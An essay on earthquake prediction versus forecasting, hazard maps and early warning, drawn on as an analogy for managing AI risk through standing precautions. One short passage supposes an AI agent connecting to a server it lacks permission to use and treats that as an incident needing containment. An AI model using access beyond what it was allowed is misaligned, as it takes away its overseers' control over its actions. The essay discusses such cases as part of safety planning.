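# From earthquake prediction to early warning, building codes and resilience as a strategy for AI risk

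## What prediction, forecasting, hazard and early warning mean

An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip suddenly past each other along a fault, a fracture in the Earth's crust. Seismologists know where many of the dangerous faults lie and roughly how often they slip, but not when the next large slip will happen. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies the country's earthquakes, says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

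Countries with active faults have found other ways to protect people. They estimate how strongly the ground is likely to shake in each place and require builders to allow for it. Some also send alerts in the seconds after a fault starts to slip, and plan in advance for recovery. These measures can help even when nobody can foresee a particular earthquake. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem, because nobody can say with confidence when an AI system will fail badly or when someone will misuse one. Judging whether similar measures would work for AI depends partly on distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably and that specialists do not all use in the same way.

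### What happens when a fault slips

After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, the Italian government asked a panel of geoscientists what scientists could and could not foresee. The panel's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, 2011), describes how stress builds slowly on a fault until the fault fails. The failure starts in a small patch and spreads rapidly across the fault surface, shifting the ground on either side and sending out seismic waves.

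A rupture takes time to spread. According to the National Research Council's *Living on an Active Earth* (2003), the rupture in the 1906 San Francisco earthquake began about 10 kilometres beneath the Golden Gate and soon reached about 2.5 kilometres per second. At that speed, its southern branch took about 40 seconds to reach the point where it died out, 100 kilometres away. A large earthquake can therefore last long enough for instruments to detect its start while much of the damage is still to come.

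Two kinds of wave matter for warning. P-waves (primary waves) squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and cover about 6 kilometres per second in the crust. S-waves (secondary waves) move the rock from side to side, cover about 3.5 kilometres per second and do more of the damage. At a distance of *d* kilometres, S-waves arrive *d*/3.5 − *d*/6 seconds after P-waves, which is about 12 seconds at 100 kilometres and a little over 2 seconds at 20 kilometres.

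Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake itself. Seismologists prefer moment magnitude, which they calculate from the area of fault that slipped, the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Older scales can give a different figure for the same earthquake. Seismologists first put the L'Aquila earthquake at 5.8 on a local scale, but its moment magnitude was 6.3.

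Intensity measures the shaking at one place. The Modified Mercalli scale (MMI) runs from I to XII and grades shaking by its effects on people, buildings and the ground. Engineers also use instrument readings such as peak ground acceleration. An earthquake has one moment magnitude, but its intensity varies from place to place. In 1906 some of the strongest shaking in San Francisco occurred on the soft sediment of China Basin and what is now the Marina district. The Loma Prieta earthquake severely damaged both neighbourhoods in 1989.

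### Prediction and forecast

A prediction is a statement that an earthquake of a given size will occur in a given place within a short, stated time. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* lists date and time, location, and magnitude as the elements a prediction must define. The time and place must also be narrow enough to act on. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, a 2024 review by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, adopts the test of whether they would allow a planned evacuation.

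Without that limit, anyone can make a correct prediction. A magnitude 4 earthquake will almost certainly strike somewhere in Italy in the coming year, so announcing one tells Italians nothing. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting would call such a statement reliable but not skilful. A forecast is reliable if its stated probabilities match what then happens, and skilful if it improves on some standard method, such as the long-term average.

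A forecast gives the probability that an earthquake of a given size will occur in an area over a stated period, from days to decades. USGS generally uses "forecast" for aftershocks and "probabilities" for longer periods, whereas the commission calls both forecasts. The commission's usage is more convenient because the two differ only in their time span and underlying data.

According to the commission, officials cannot at present turn a forecast into a prediction by sounding an alarm when the probability passes a threshold. Suppose the long-term record gives a 0.01% chance of a large earthquake in a small area over a short period, and a burst of small earthquakes raises that a hundredfold, to 1%. If officials evacuated the area every time the probability reached 1%, about 99 evacuations in 100 would be false alarms. If they waited for 50%, they would never evacuate and would miss every earthquake.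 As long as the probability stays low, moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed earthquakes, or the reverse. An alarm also gives the public less information than the forecast, because it reduces a probability to a yes or no.

A precursor, an observable change showing that an earthquake is coming, would make prediction possible. The commission calls a precursor "diagnostic" only if it indicates the earthquake's place, time and magnitude with high probability. No search had found one by the time of the commission's report.

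Foreshocks show how hard the standard is to meet. A foreshock is an earthquake that comes before a larger one, but seismologists can identify it as a foreshock only after the larger one has happened. Mizrahi and colleagues note that no known physical difference sets foreshocks apart from other earthquakes in a cluster. In Kumamoto, Japan, in 2016, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake seemed to be the main event until a magnitude 7.3 followed 28 hours later. USGS puts the worldwide chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%, so an observation can raise the odds of a larger earthquake a good deal and still fall far short of being a precursor.

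### Hazard, risk and early warning

Hazard is how often a place will experience shaking of a given strength. Risk is the expected harm, which depends on the hazard, exposure (who and what is there) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). An active fault under an empty desert creates high hazard but almost no risk, while a less active fault under a city of old brick houses may create high risk. The United Nations working group on disaster terminology adds capacity to these factors, defined as the strengths and resources a society has for managing the danger.

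Nobody can make a natural fault slip less often, so earthquake protection has to reduce exposure and vulnerability or increase capacity. Much of it consists of standing precautions, which are protective measures, such as building codes, that stay in force whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt.

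An early warning is an alert sent after an event has begun but before its harm reaches the recipient. The United Nations definition is wider and covers systems that let people act "in advance of hazardous events", such as a cyclone that meteorologists may track for days before it reaches land. An earthquake warning is sent after the fault has begun to slip but before the strong shaking arrives. The sensors detect the earthquake itself, so the system needs no precursor.

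| Term | Content of the statement | When someone issues it | Action it supports | Need for a precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An earthquake of a stated size will strike a stated place within a short, stated time | Before the earthquake | Evacuation, temporary closures | Yes, in practice |
| Forecast | The probability of an earthquake of a given size in an area over days to decades | At any time, with updates after large earthquakes | Preparedness, long-term planning, caution during aftershocks | No, though short-term forecasts draw on recent earthquakes |
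| Hazard | How often a place will experience shaking of a given strength | As a long-term estimate, with periodic revisions | Building codes, choice of sites | No |
| Risk | Expected deaths, injuries and losses | As a long-term estimate that changes as towns grow or rebuild | Strengthening of weak buildings, insurance, emergency budgets | No |
| Early warning | An earthquake has begun and shaking will soon arrive | After the rupture starts, before strong shaking reaches the recipient | Taking cover, slowing trains, stopping machinery | No |

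### Three statements to classify

In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) expected a magnitude 6 earthquake on the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault before 1993. This was the first prediction that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* calls it a "prediction" in one sentence and a "forecast" in the next.

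By the definitions above, the Parkfield prediction was a forecast. It specified the place and size, but its window of about eight years was too long for an evacuation. It also carried a probability, usually given as 95%. The date was based on the average interval between past earthquakes, which USGS put at 22 years, and not on any precursor. The deadline also depended on the statistical method. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out that January 1993 was the end of a two-sided confidence interval, which allowed for an earthquake before 1985, although everyone already knew that none had occurred. The more appropriate one-sided interval ended in October 1991.

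How we judge the statement depends on whether we call it a prediction or a forecast. The earthquake came in 2004, so the statement failed as a prediction. As a forecast, it had left a 5% chance of such an outcome, so the result counts heavily against the model but does not refute it outright.

USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a forecast: a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area during those thirty years. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 4% a year, or roughly 1 in 8,600 on any given day. The thirty-year chance is a very good reason to strengthen a weak house, though the daily chance is too low to justify leaving town this week.

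The estimate also depends on what scientists know at the time. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave 70% for that period. USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) gave 62% before 2032, based on new data and revised theory. The 72% includes an allowance for unknown faults, according to USGS's *Map of known active faults and earthquake probabilities*.

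The figure covers an earthquake anywhere in the region, so it is not a hazard estimate for a particular address, where the shaking will depend on distance and soil. For hazard estimates, the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes* refers readers to the national hazard maps, which show how strongly the ground is likely to shake within 50 years.

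A phone alert that arrives eight seconds before the shaking is an early warning, though it feels like a prediction to the person holding the phone. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, explains that such alerts are not predictions. The earthquake has already begun, and the S-wave is about 28 kilometres away. The alert's value depends on what a person or a machine can do in eight seconds.

### The AI terms, and two meanings of "warning sign"

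In AI safety, a capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. Developers often use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, tighter security or narrower access may be required once a model passes a certain level of skill at cyberattack. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development or use causes harm or an unauthorised action.

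In AI, a warning sign is an observation that people take as evidence that a serious failure or misuse is approaching. People use the phrase to claim either that a system could do harm or that harm is about to happen. Most of the argument over how far AI safety should rely on warning signs depends on which claim the speaker means.

If an evaluation shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, testers have learned that serious harm is possible but not when it might happen, much like geologists who find an active fault under a city. The sensible response is a standing precaution, such as restricting who can use the model and monitoring what they do with it. Unlike a city, which can't change its fault, a developer can also reduce the hazard itself by retraining the model or declining to release it.

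Suppose that one user of the model moves over several days from general questions about network security to a working attack on a named hospital. This is a sign that harm is imminent, and it calls for action within hours to stop that user and protect that hospital. It is also the AI counterpart of an earthquake precursor. Anyone who proposes to rely on such signs has to show how often they appear when no harm follows and how often harm comes without them, as seismologists ask of precursors.

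People who mistake a sign of capability for a sign of imminence expect a disaster soon, and may dismiss the finding when none arrives. Others may see no sign of imminence and conclude that precautions can wait, even though the capability already exists.

Some so-called AI warning signs belong in neither group. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) connects to a server it has no permission to use, the incident has already begun. An alert at that moment is an early warning in the earthquake sense if the worst of the harm is still to come. Its value then depends on containment, which means stopping a detected event from spreading or causing further harm.

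## How earthquake protection came to rest on measures other than prediction

Japan and California adopted earthquake rules for buildings before the large official prediction programmes began. Japan wrote earthquake forces into its building rules in 1924, a year after the Kanto earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in and around Tokyo. In 1933, after an earthquake at Long Beach wrecked many schools, California passed the Field Act, which covers school construction, and the Riley Act, which covers most other buildings. The prediction programmes began about thirty years later, and both places kept tightening their codes while those programmes ran.

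| Period | Building codes and similar measures | Prediction and forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s and 1930s | Japan's first national earthquake rules for buildings (1924); California's Field and Riley Acts (1933) | Individual scientists study prediction, but no public measure depends on it |
| 1960s and 1970s | California strengthens its rules after the San Fernando earthquake (1971) | Japan starts a national research programme (1965); China evacuates Haicheng (1975); Japan passes a law built on prediction (1978) |
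| 1980s and 1990s | Japan revises its building standard (1981) and promotes the strengthening of older buildings (1995) | Parkfield experiment begins (1985); seismologists argue over whether prediction is possible (1997) |
| Since 2000 | Japan passes new laws on tsunami protection (2011) | Parkfield earthquake (2004); international commission reports (2011); Japan stops relying on prediction (2017) and introduces advisories based on probability (2019) |

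Over this period governments changed their minds about how much prediction could add to the other measures. Expectations were highest in the mid-1970s.

### The optimism of the 1970s

Many seismologists then thought that routine prediction was about a decade away, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. They thought so because rock under heavy stress in the laboratory swells slightly before it breaks, as small cracks open inside it. This swelling, called dilatancy, should change the speed of seismic waves passing through the rock, and some researchers reported changes of 10 to 20% before real earthquakes. If faults generally behaved this way, seismologists could monitor wave speeds and issue a warning when they changed.

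In 1974 the US government asked for advice on public policy for "an expected earthquake prediction capability". The National Academy of Sciences responded with *Earthquake Prediction and Public Policy* (1975), written by a panel under the sociologist Ralph Turner. The panel thought such a capability might be imminent, but acknowledged that no region had enough instruments for dependable prediction, except perhaps one small area of California.

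Much of the panel's advice concerned what could go wrong even if the science worked. A prediction might cover a window of weeks or months, too long for a city to stay empty or keep its gas and power lines shut. Demolishing weak buildings would not be worth the money if the earthquake was unlikely. A wrong prediction combined with a bad public response could cost more than an unpredicted earthquake. The panel still expected prediction to save many lives, though it would do less to protect property, and recommended further investment, putting research ahead of operational systems.

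Although the panel expected prediction to arrive soon, it wanted communities to adopt building codes and land-use rules straight away, without waiting for it. They should then use prediction alongside existing measures rather than in place of them. The panel also pointed out that a prediction would do more good where most buildings could already withstand an earthquake.

### Haicheng, Tangshan and Parkfield

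On 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in north-eastern China, after officials had ordered people out of their homes. USGS reports that the earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90% of the structures in a city of 90,000. An earthquake at that hour, in freezing weather, might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties in the area. Western journals reported very few deaths, and Haicheng became the leading evidence that prediction could work.

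Later casualty figures were less impressive. *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), by Geller, Jackson and colleagues, cited an official Chinese publication of 1988 that gave 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. USGS's *Historic Earthquakes* puts the deaths at more than 2,000. Some of the dead had survived the earthquake itself. Cold killed 372 people as they camped outdoors in midwinter in the following days, and fire killed 341.

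The claim that hardly anyone died is false on these numbers, but they do not show that the evacuation failed. Deaths and injuries together come to about 18,300 on the 1988 figures, less than a fifth of the 100,000 casualties that USGS mentions as a rough estimate for what would have happened without the evacuation. Although that estimate is rough, far more people would almost certainly have died if they had been indoors, because the city lost nearly all its buildings.

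It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to prediction. Chinese observers had reported changes in groundwater, land elevation and animal behaviour for months, but the immediate trigger for the evacuation was a burst of foreshocks that began more than a day before the main earthquake. Residents could feel many of them, and Geller and colleagues suggested that some people may have left on their own initiative. They also noted that the Cultural Revolution was still under way and that belief in prediction had become a test of political loyalty, which gave officials a reason to exaggerate.

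Less than eighteen months later, in July 1976, an earthquake at Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people. Nobody had predicted it, and it had no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's. The Haicheng evacuation depended on such foreshocks, which precede only some large earthquakes. Evacuating in response to them can save lives, but a country that relied on them would have had no protection at Tangshan.

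Parkfield offered a cleaner test, because seismologists chose the place in advance. Researchers surrounded that stretch of the San Andreas fault with instruments to record any precursors of the earthquake that Bakun and Lindh expected. When the earthquake finally came in 2004, the instruments had recorded no precursor useful for issuing a warning. Meanwhile, as Geller and colleagues pointed out, damaging earthquakes had struck California at Loma Prieta in 1989, Landers in 1992 and Northridge in 1994, all on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. Parkfield is a small sample, only one section of one fault, but it was where American seismologists had the best reason to expect success.

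### The argument of 1997

Drawing on this record, Geller and colleagues argued that predictions must be precise, with few false alarms and few misses, to justify an evacuation. They gave one theoretical and one empirical reason for thinking that nobody would achieve this.

The theoretical reason is that small and large earthquakes seem to start in the same way. Their sizes also follow a smooth statistical pattern over most of the range. Geller and colleagues took this as evidence that the crust is in a state physicists call self-organised criticality, in which any small slip has some chance of cascading into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of stress and rock strength throughout a large volume of crust, most of which instruments cannot reach. On this view, a large earthquake is a small one that happens not to stop, so there is no special preparatory state to detect.

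The empirical reason was that the evidence for precursors was poor. Researchers had reported thousands, but nearly always after the earthquake, often from a single instrument, and with no agreed definition of an anomaly. When a group of prediction researchers set validation criteria and invited nominations, it received 31, and none fully met the criteria. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases.

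Three seismologists replied in the same journal later that year. Wyss, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997), objected that foreshocks precede 10 to 30% of large earthquakes, by days to months, so some preparatory process must exist. He also denied that earthquakes are random, because strain builds up for decades or centuries before a great earthquake and falls when the fault slips. He cited a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Hawaii in 1975 that scientists had anticipated from strain measurements. Aceves and Park argued that the field was young. Because large earthquakes are rare, each test of a hypothesis takes years, so methods a few decades old had not yet been fairly tested.

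Geller and colleagues answered the point about foreshocks by comparing earthquakes to car accidents. Speeding often precedes a crash, but very few instances of speeding lead to one, so nobody could use it to predict a particular crash. Foreshocks have the same weakness, since seismologists can recognise them only in hindsight. They also replied that earthquakes occur too irregularly for researchers to predict a useful date from the build-up of strain. The changes in wave speed that had encouraged researchers in the 1970s were, they reported, artefacts. Tests with explosions, which let researchers control the source of the waves, had found no such changes.

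The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wyss asked whether something measurable happens before some earthquakes, and his foreshock figures support him. Geller and colleagues asked whether anyone could use such a signal to order an evacuation, and the record supports their answer that no one could. Their title overstates what they showed, since decades of failure cannot prove that prediction is impossible. They conceded this when they wrote that the difference between "inherently impossible" and "fiendishly difficult" does not matter in practice.

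The argument was mostly about research money. Aceves and Park agreed that reducing earthquake hazards was more valuable in the near term, and asked only that prediction research continue. Geller and colleagues wanted to emphasize basic earthquake science, long-term hazard estimates and early warning. Nobody in the exchange proposed relying on prediction for public safety in the meantime.

### Short-term probabilities after L'Aquila

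That left officials with a problem, because people want to know whether they are in danger when their region starts to shake more than usual. Telling them that nobody can predict earthquakes does not answer that question.

Small earthquakes had shaken the area around L'Aquila for months before the fatal one in April 2009, and a local laboratory technician had been issuing predictions based on measurements of radon gas. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, found that at least two of those predictions were false alarms, and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

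In its 2011 report, the commission recommended that governments give the public short-term probabilities instead. It wanted civil protection agencies to track how the chance of a large earthquake changes from day to day, and authoritative scientific sources to publish the figures regularly, in quiet periods as well as in crises, so that people would have something to compare a raised figure with. It also wanted scientists to test each forecasting model for reliability and skill before agencies used it.

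It also recommended that officials decide in advance what to do at different levels of probability. A 1% chance is too low to justify an evacuation, but a hospital can check its generators and a family can move a bed away from a heavy bookcase with very little effort.

Research has moved in the same direction. *From Earthquake Prediction Research to Time-Variable Seismic Hazard Assessment Applications*, a review of national prediction programmes since the Second World War, describes a shift towards models in which each earthquake changes the odds of the next. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, tests such models in regions including California, Italy, Japan and New Zealand. This testing addresses one of Geller and colleagues' main complaints about the 1970s, that researchers had not stated their predictions as testable hypotheses.

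### Japan's Tokai law

Japan went further than any other democracy in building public policy on prediction. In 1976 researchers warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake might soon strike the Tokai region, around Shizuoka, south-west of Tokyo. They based the warning on the intervals between past earthquakes. Two years later parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act.

The Central Disaster Management Council, which sets national disaster policy, describes the procedure in *Background to the Review and Main Points of the Report*. The Japan Meteorological Agency monitored strainmeters and other instruments around the clock. If the agency took an anomaly to be a precursor, its director would report to the prime minister, who would issue a warning declaration after a cabinet meeting. Bullet trains would stop, and police would close motorways to ordinary traffic. The designated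 area had about 13 million residents, and those in places at risk from tsunamis or landslides would evacuate. Geller, who taught in Tokyo for many years, says in a presentation on the scheme that the alarm would have meant an earthquake was expected within three days.

No prime minister ever issued the declaration. The Tokai earthquake did not occur, while others struck elsewhere, including Kobe in 1995 and the Pacific coast of Tohoku in 2011, where the earthquake and tsunami killed around 18,500 people. The Japan Times (2018) reported that critics of the law argued that a prediction would probably fail and that the science was too uncertain to justify such drastic measures.

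The law may also have given the public too much confidence. According to Geller and colleagues, 34.6% of respondents to a government poll in September 1995, eight months after Kobe, thought the Tokai earthquake could be predicted. About half of that group thought the same of every earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. The poll did not measure whether people elsewhere prepared less because of Tokai.

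While Japan waited for a prediction, it also maintained protections that didn't depend on one. *The Working Group's Report and the Government's Response*, a presentation by Hirose of the Cabinet Office, lists stronger buildings, sea walls, evacuation routes, drills, rescue and reconstruction among the country's earthquake measures. It puts the prediction-based steps in brackets, as an extra in case instruments detect something abnormal.

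### The retreat of 2017

The government's experts eventually gave up the assumption behind the law. *On the Predictability of Large Earthquakes along the Nankai Trough* (2017), by a Cabinet Office study group, reviewed the evidence, including the L'Aquila commission's report. The Nankai Trough is an undersea boundary between tectonic plates that runs about 800 kilometres along Japan's southern coast, with the Tokai region at its eastern end. In September 2017 a working group under the seismologist Naoshi Hirata told the disaster management minister that nobody could predict an earthquake along the trough with a high degree of certainty.

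The change took effect that November. The city of Shimada, in Shizuoka prefecture, told residents in *Response to "Information Related to the Nankai Trough Earthquake"* (2017) that the government would in effect no longer issue warning declarations. The notice explained that officials had until then regarded the Tokai earthquake as the only one in Japan that might be predictable.

The working group did not ask parliament to repeal the law. The Japan Times (2017) said it should have, and wanted the money and staff moved to preparing for earthquakes that come without warning. In a Seismological Society of Japan monograph, *Earthquake Forecasting, the Large-Scale Earthquake Act and Disaster Research* (2017), Geller called for the law to be abolished immediately. So did Katsuhiko Ishibashi, whose 1976 work had started the alarm about Tokai.

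### The Nankai Trough advisories

The working group wanted something to replace the old alarm because large Nankai earthquakes sometimes come in pairs. Two struck in 1854, and the most recent pair came in 1944 and 1946. If one half of the trough breaks, the other half is more dangerous than usual for a while, though nobody can say whether it will break that week or years later.

The replacement came into use in May 2019. Japan's Cabinet Office explains in *Review and Improvement of the Response to the First Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* (2026) that a prediction accurate enough to act on is not feasible, but scientists can judge that a large earthquake has become relatively more likely. The meteorological agency can therefore issue an advisory or a stronger notice called a megaquake warning. It reserves the warning for cases such as a magnitude 8 earthquake on one part of the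 trough. Residents elsewhere along the coast who could not escape a tsunami in time would then leave for a week. Both notices are forecasts rather than predictions under the general definitions used for earthquakes.

The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki, at the south-western end of the trough. The agency said a new major earthquake was more likely than normal, but that this was "not an indication that a major earthquake will definitely occur", as quoted in TRT World's *Japan's 'megaquake' warning, explained*. People bought up emergency supplies and transport operators changed their services. No great earthquake followed, and the government lifted its call for extra caution on 15 August.

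The probabilities behind the notices are low. The Cabinet Office revised them in March 2026 using a larger set of past earthquakes, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Japan Raises the Odds of a Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2026).

| Situation | Chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week, earlier estimate | Estimate of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | – | About 0.1% |
| After an advisory | About 0.4% | 1% |
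| After a megaquake warning | About 7% | 10% |

On the new figures, 99 in 100 advisories and nine in ten megaquake warnings would be followed by a week without a great earthquake. The uneventful week in August 2024 was therefore the expected result, and is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right. Japan would have to issue about a hundred advisories before it could expect one great earthquake to follow within the week, so nobody will be able to test the 1% estimate from Nankai's own record. The estimate more than doubled when officials widened the data, which gives some idea of its uncertainty.

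As with the San Francisco Bay forecast, a small short-term chance adds up. If it stayed at 0.1% a week, it would come to about 79% over thirty years. Official thirty-year estimates vary with the method. Nippon.com's *Los terremotos de la fosa de Nankai y del área metropolitana de Tokio* reports that the government's September 2025 revision gave 60% to more than 90% on one model and 20% to 50% on another. Even a 20% chance justifies preparation whether or not an advisory is in force. In the worst case officials have modelled, a tsunami kills more than 200,000 people, but early evacuation and effective warnings reduce this to about 90,000.

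Japanese seismologists are still debating how people should use the advisories, and the Seismological Society devoted much of a 2026 monograph on the Nankai system to the subject. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post's *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* reported a seabed study suggesting that the Nankai fault's "locked zone", where the plates stick together, is far less fixed than scientists had believed.

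Officials faced another decision under the system on 8 November 2026, when an earthquake shook Aichi and Shizuoka prefectures. The meteorological agency put its magnitude at 5.7, according to The Indian Express' *22 injured as magnitude 5.7 earthquake hits central Japan* (2026), and told residents to expect more strong shaking over the following week. An expert panel then looked for changes along the Nankai Trough and found none. Hirata, who chaired the panel, said that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake", as quoted in News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*. The panel's finding could not support so strong a claim, because great earthquakes can occur with no detectable change beforehand. But in the same statement he said that a Nankai earthquake could still happen and that people should prepare in their daily lives for one at any time.

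## Estimating hazard without naming a date

People preparing for an earthquake that could come at any time still need to know how strong an earthquake to prepare for. Someone designing a hospital, for example, needs to know how hard the ground may shake beneath it and how often, because extra strength costs money. Engineers get those figures from probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which adds up the danger from every earthquake source near a site without predicting which will slip next.

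Cornell, an American civil engineer, set out the method in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968). At the time, seismologists often gave engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity, and seldom defined it. Cornell objected that one figure does not show how quickly the danger falls as a designer makes a building stronger. He also thought seismologists would tend to give more cautious figures for more important projects, and so make a decision about cost and safety that belonged to the design engineer. He wanted them to estimate how often earthquakes occur and leave that decision to the engineer.

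### From earthquake sources to a rate of strong shaking

The analyst starts by listing every source that could shake the site. Some are faults, and others are areas where earthquakes occur without visible faults. In one of Cornell's examples, deep sediment hid the rock beneath a plain, so he treated earthquakes as equally likely anywhere under it. One of the two visible faults nearby had no recorded earthquakes, but he gave it about the same activity as the other because their geology was similar.

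Analysts then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. They usually start from the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year at or above magnitude *M*. The constant *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is usually close to 1, so earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 6 or more. Analysts can therefore use records of common small earthquakes to estimate how often rare large ones occur. Cornell used a Turkish record covering 1,953 years, which implied about one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years along 650 kilometres of fault.

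Analysts next estimate how strongly each earthquake would shake the site. For firm ground in southern California, Cornell used the approximate formula *I* = 8 + 1.5*M* − 2.5 ln *R*, where *I* is Modified Mercalli intensity, *M* is magnitude and *R* is the distance to the earthquake's focus in kilometres. One more unit of magnitude adds 1.5 to the intensity, and doubling the distance subtracts about 1.7. Real shaking varies around such averages, so analysts now estimate the chance that shaking from a given earthquake will exceed a chosen level.

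Finally, the analyst multiplies each source's rate by that chance and adds the results. The following example uses an invented site and a shaking level of 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Source | Earthquakes per year | Chance that each exceeds 0.4 g | Exceedances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A, magnitude 7 every 200 years | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Background earthquakes, magnitude 6 every 20 years | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
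| Total | | | 0.0025 |

Shaking at the site is expected to exceed 0.4 g about 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years on average. If the rate is λ, the chance of at least one exceedance in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Over 50 years, this is about 12%.

A background earthquake rarely shakes this site hard, but background earthquakes contribute two-fifths of the total because they are ten times as frequent as earthquakes on Fault A. If no one had found Fault A, the estimated total would fall to 0.001 a year and the 50-year chance to about 5%, and no one could detect the mistake from the arithmetic alone.

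Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking produces a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking at the site will exceed each level. For his Turkish site, Cornell found that a designer could halve the chance of shaking beyond the design level by designing for an intensity about 0.7 higher. Repeating the calculation for many places produces a hazard map.

### What a return period means

The 400 years in the example is a return period, the average time between exceedances. It does not mean that strong shaking comes at regular intervals or that the site is safe for 400 years after it last happened. The chance of at least one exceedance in any 400 years is about 63%.

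Hazard maps often express the same idea as a probability over 50 years. If the probability is *P*, the return period is −50/ln(1 − *P*), which is about 2,475 years for 2% and 475 years for 10%. Dividing 50 by the probability gives 2,500 and 500, which is close because the probabilities are small. A return period of 2,475 years is only another way to express a small annual probability, so estimating it doesn't require observing a site for that long.

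A 475-year map shows the level of shaking that each site has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years. Stronger shaking is possible, and the map does not show how much stronger. Beauval (2010) criticised a study for calling the 475-year level the "maximum" and comparing it with the strongest shaking on record.

The choice of return period can change a hazard map even if scientists' view of the faults stays the same. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) compares two maps of the United States. The 1982 map showed the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of about 500 years. The 1996 map used a 2% chance, which raised the return period to about 2,500 years. Largely because of this change, the mapped hazard in the New Madrid zone of the central United States went from about a third of the hazard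 along the San Andreas fault to exceeding it.

The formula also assumes that earthquakes occur at a constant rate and that one does not affect the chance of the next. Cornell knew that this conflicted with the idea that a fault needs time to rebuild strain after it slips. He judged the assumption good enough for engineering because the record of large earthquakes, once seismologists had excluded aftershocks and swarms, did not clearly contradict it. Wong (2013) points out in *How big, how bad, how often* that the usual calculation therefore applies to any 50-year period, not specifically to the next 50 years.

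Analysts can assume that an earthquake becomes more likely as time passes since the last one, but they then need to know how regularly earthquakes recur. Few records are long enough to show this. At Pallett Creek on the San Andreas fault, geologists found nine intervals between large earthquakes, with an average of 132 years and a standard deviation of 105 years. Their estimates of the chance of another large earthquake before 2019 ranged from 7% to 51%.

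### How the maps failed at Wenchuan and Tohoku

In 2008 a magnitude 7.9 earthquake near Wenchuan, in China's Sichuan province, killed more than 80,000 people. It occurred on the Longmenshan fault, where an earlier map had shown a low hazard because instruments had recorded few earthquakes there. The map implied a less than 10% chance that shaking would exceed 0.16 g within 50 years, and engineers would expect little damage to buildings from shaking below that level.

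Other evidence pointed to a greater danger, according to Stein and colleagues. The Tibetan Plateau is pushing over the Sichuan basin at this fault, and satellite positioning showed movement of 1 to 3 millimetres a year. At that rate, 500 to 1,000 years of movement is enough for a magnitude 7 earthquake, and a longer wait allows a larger one. Instruments had been recording earthquakes for only about a century, so the lack of large earthquakes in their records was weak evidence of safety.

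Japan had much better data before the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011. Stein and colleagues report that the 2010 national map gave less than a 0.1% chance over 30 years of shaking at "6-lower" on Japan's intensity scale, which goes up to 7. That corresponds to a return period of at least 30,000 years, but shaking of that strength occurred within two years.

The mapmakers themselves reported more mixed results. In *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan*, Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues (2012) compared the recorded shaking with their map of the intensities that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The map had allowed for almost all of the shaking in Miyagi prefecture. But it badly underestimated the shaking in parts of Fukushima and northern Ibaraki, where instruments recorded "6-upper" at places mapped as only "5-lower" or "5-upper".

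It failed there mainly because the experts behind the map did not allow for an earthquake large enough to rupture many regions at once. They had divided the seabed off the coast into eight regions and looked in each for earthquakes of similar size that recurred. Off Miyagi, they gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. In 2011, five segments broke together and released about 150 times as much energy as the expected earthquake.

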